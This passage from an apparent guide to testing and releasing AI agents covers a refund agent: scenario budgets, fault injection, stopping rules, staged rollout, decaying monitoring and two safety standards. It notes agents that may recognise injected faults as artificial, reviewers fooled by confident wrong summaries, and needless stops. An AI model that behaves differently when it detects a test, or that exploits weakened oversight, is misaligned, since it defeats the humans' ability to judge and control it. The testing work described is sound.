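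If each condition's four values are equally likely, an average run has six abnormal conditions out of eight. The agent may stop at the first one and never reach the others. Testers can fix this by making each condition normal half the time, which leaves four abnormal conditions on average. However, a particular combination of four abnormal values then has only about an 85% chance of appearing at least once. Either way, the failure rate in these runs isn't an estimate for real use, where most things work most of the time.

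The remaining 1,500 runs go to an independent team, which might write 150 scenarios and run each ten times. The developers don't see the scenarios, so they can't prepare the agent for them. If the agent fails in 1% of the developers' scenarios and 20% of the independent team's, the developers' fixes haven't carried over to new cases.

Suppose a team runs 150 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If a scenario makes the agent fail half the time, ten runs will almost certainly show it. By the rule of three, the result therefore suggests that fewer than 2% of the scenarios this team might write would make the agent fail that often. The calculation uses the 150 scenarios, not the 1,500 runs, because repeated runs of one scenario are not new scenarios.

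A held-back scenario loses its value once the developers have seen it, so the team could use 75 scenarios in the first round and save the others until the developers have fixed the failures found in that round. The team should include people with knowledge the developers lack, such as someone from card payments, to avoid sharing the developers' blind spots. It also shouldn't rely on the model under test to write the scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related danger in software, where people gradually come to judge an agent's work by the code and tests it wrote earlier.

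The order of the work matters as much as how it is divided. Search and random combinations should come first, because they are likely to lead to changes in the system. The representative cases should come after the last change, since a result with no failures applies only to the version tested, and the independent team should go last.

A small update to an agent with a good record might need more representative cases and less searching for failures. An agent that can delete data or injure someone needs the opposite, because even one such failure may be too many and its ordinary failure rate is a poor guide to the worst case.

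### Test the response to an unfamiliar state

No set of test conditions includes everything that can go wrong, so testers also need to know what the agent does when it doesn't understand its situation. For most agents, the reasonable responses are to stop, ask, or hand the work over safely.

Fault injection can test this if the faults are strange enough. In chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* traces to Netflix, engineers inject faults into the live service. For the refund agent, testers could have the ledger return dates in 2031, the payment service reply with an undocumented status code, or two staff members give opposite orders. The faults don't have to be likely, because the test is whether the agent notices that something is wrong and limits the damage.

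The testers have to define a safe response before they begin:

- **Stopping** means that no money goes out until the agent knows what has already been paid.
- **Asking** means that the question reaches somebody who can answer it, and that the agent waits.
- **Handing over** means that the next person learns what the agent has done, including any payment it couldn't confirm.

The score shouldn't depend only on whether the agent closes the case, or it will reward guesses and reckless repairs like the email agent's reset.

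Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one. *When Messages Go Wrong* uses matched runs to study how communication faults spread and which ones cause silent failures, where nothing visibly goes wrong. The comparison also shows whether the agent is too cautious. If it stops needlessly in 2% of 10,000 daily cases, staff get 200 extra cases a day and may start approving them without reading. An agent that always stops or never stops shows no judgement, so the shop should report missed stops and needless stops together.

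An agent that handles fifty similar faults may only have rehearsed its response. To test whether the response is general, the developers could work on the agent using only tool failures, while the testers use only false messages and conflicting orders. They could then swap the two groups of faults. This follows the logic of the Dutch experiment on varied practice, in which pilots faced a test that their drills hadn't included.

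Stopping isn't always safe. Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the roads, and Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Testers should therefore keep the simulation running after the agent has stopped or handed over, to see whether the staff notice the case and can tell that the customer may already have the money. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its work may simply confirm the explanation. Testers can check for this by giving the staff some confident but wrong summaries and counting how many they catch.

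Finally, somebody has to check the test itself. If a fault never reaches the agent, or the agent recognises it as artificial, the test isn't evidence of how the agent would behave in a real emergency. *SSCBench* (2026) is a benchmark for whether fault-injection tests of agents are valid evidence. As a safety measure, the fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* labels each altered response. Testers need such labels for their records but should keep them where the agent can't read them.

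### Decide in advance when to stop

Testers who stop when the results look good will tend to stop after a lucky streak. Suppose the refund agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary cases. It has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. But if the developers allow themselves five attempts at the 3,000 cases and change the agent after each failed attempt, it has a more than 20% chance of passing, even if the changes do nothing.

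They can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts beforehand and making each one stricter. With five attempts, a system that bad should have only a 1% chance of passing each one, which takes about 4,600 clean cases instead of 3,000. Every attempt also needs new cases, because the developers have already seen the old ones.

For the refund agent, the shop might agree to finish testing when all of the following are true:

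- Each unsafe command from the STPA analysis has at least one test in which the agent could have given it.
- The final version has completed all 3,000 representative cases without a serious failure.
- The last 1,000 runs of adversarial search have found no new type of serious failure.
- The independent team has found no serious failure in its latest set of scenarios.

The condition about adversarial search is the weakest, because a search can stop finding failures when it gets stuck as well as when few remain. The shop should also decide what counts as serious before it sees any results, because otherwise a failure found the day before release may seem minor.

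Finishing the tests doesn't mean that the agent is ready. The people who decide on the release need to know what the tests left open, in terms they can use. For example:

> The agent issued no double refunds in 3,000 cases from last month. We are 95% confident that it issues them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. At 10,000 cases a day, that could still mean up to ten double refunds daily. Last month had no outage. In simulated outages, we tried nearly all combinations of four conditions but few of the orders in which they could occur. We did not test outages longer than six hours or with more than 500 open cases.

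The second sentence is likely to surprise a manager who has heard only that the agent passed every test. The last sentence states when the shop should switch the agent off.

### Release in stages

Real use soon provides more cases than any test budget. If the shop has 10,000 refund cases a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 95% chance of happening within three days. More generally, the time needed for a 95% chance of detecting at least one failure is:

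days ≈ 3 ÷ (cases per day × failure rate × share of failures that monitoring detects)

If monitoring detects only half of the failures, the shop has to wait six days. If it detects none, waiting longer won't help. Double refunds, for example, can go undetected because customers who receive too much money may not complain. To find them, the shop would have to compare its bank statements with its refund cases. If it does that once a month, the agent will handle about 300,000 cases between checks, and a 1-in-10,000 failure will happen about 30 times before anyone looks.

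The tests didn't rule out up to ten double refunds a day at full volume, so the shop should start smaller, perhaps with 500 cases a day for six days. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one double refund in that time and should expect about three. If the bank statements show none, the shop can move to 10,000 cases a day and look for rarer failures. It can also cap the size of each refund and the total for the day.

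This is acceptable because the worst likely outcome is a small loss for the shop. A robotaxi company can't reasonably wait until a pedestrian is hurt to learn how often that happens. For a failure that kills people or can't be undone, a staged release limits the harm done before someone intervenes, but it doesn't replace finding the failure beforehand.

Small stages also miss some conditions. An outage that happens once a year has less than a 1% chance of falling in any given three days. Cases may queue for staff at 10,000 a day but never at 500, just as ten Waymo cars would not have overwhelmed 70 assistants. The shop could cover at least part of this gap by rehearsing a brief outage during an early stage, when there are only a few cases and staff are standing by.

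Someone must also have the authority to reverse a stage. Carlucci and colleagues examined what leading AI developers publish about their safety procedures and found a named controller who could expand a deployment but none who could reduce it. The companies may have such a person internally. The shop can solve this by naming one person who can pause refunds at any hour and measuring how long a pause takes.

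Monitoring can get worse even when the agent stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions accumulate, alerts that never find anything get removed, and work grows faster than the number of reviewers. Each change may be reasonable, but together they weaken control. A new model can suddenly make monitoring inadequate too, because people set it up for the old model. The shop should therefore treat a new model as a new release and repeat the stages. Between releases, it can track how long staff take to act on an alert and how many exceptions are in force.

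### Two standards from automated driving

Carmakers already have standards that cover much of this process. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. The Cruise collision is a similar case.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the car until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through random simulation and long drives, and keep watching for them after release. Any they discover join the known group. The standard's guidance includes STPA as one way to find scenarios before anyone encounters them on the road.

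For the refund agent, a lost confirmation would be a known hazardous scenario, and the emails about banks would be an unknown one. The scheme makes developers plan for both, but nobody can measure how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain. A target for accident-free driving doesn't solve this, since meeting it may take hundreds of millions of miles. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can follow the standard and accept different levels of risk.

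UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Its principal author was Koopman, who criticised how Cruise and Waymo handled their incidents. The standard requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It lists many hazards and mistakes that developers have to consider, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a passing score.

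It also calls for developers to monitor whether the claims in the safety case stay true. Suppose the shop's argument depends on the ledger never being more than five minutes late. The shop should measure the delay continuously and treat a ten-minute delay as a failure of the argument, even if nobody has been paid twice. This monitoring can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Waymo could have monitored the number of requests waiting for each remote assistant in the same way.

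Because UL 4600 sets no passing score, an assessor can find an argument complete and well supported without deciding that the car is safe enough for the public. The standard's lists help developers remember known problems, but they can't include a problem that nobody has met. Leveson has also criticised safety cases in general, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

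An independent assessor reduces this risk, but one who only reads the developer's argument is likely to follow its line of thought. Assessors who can also write their own scenarios and run them on the product are more likely to find what the developer left out.
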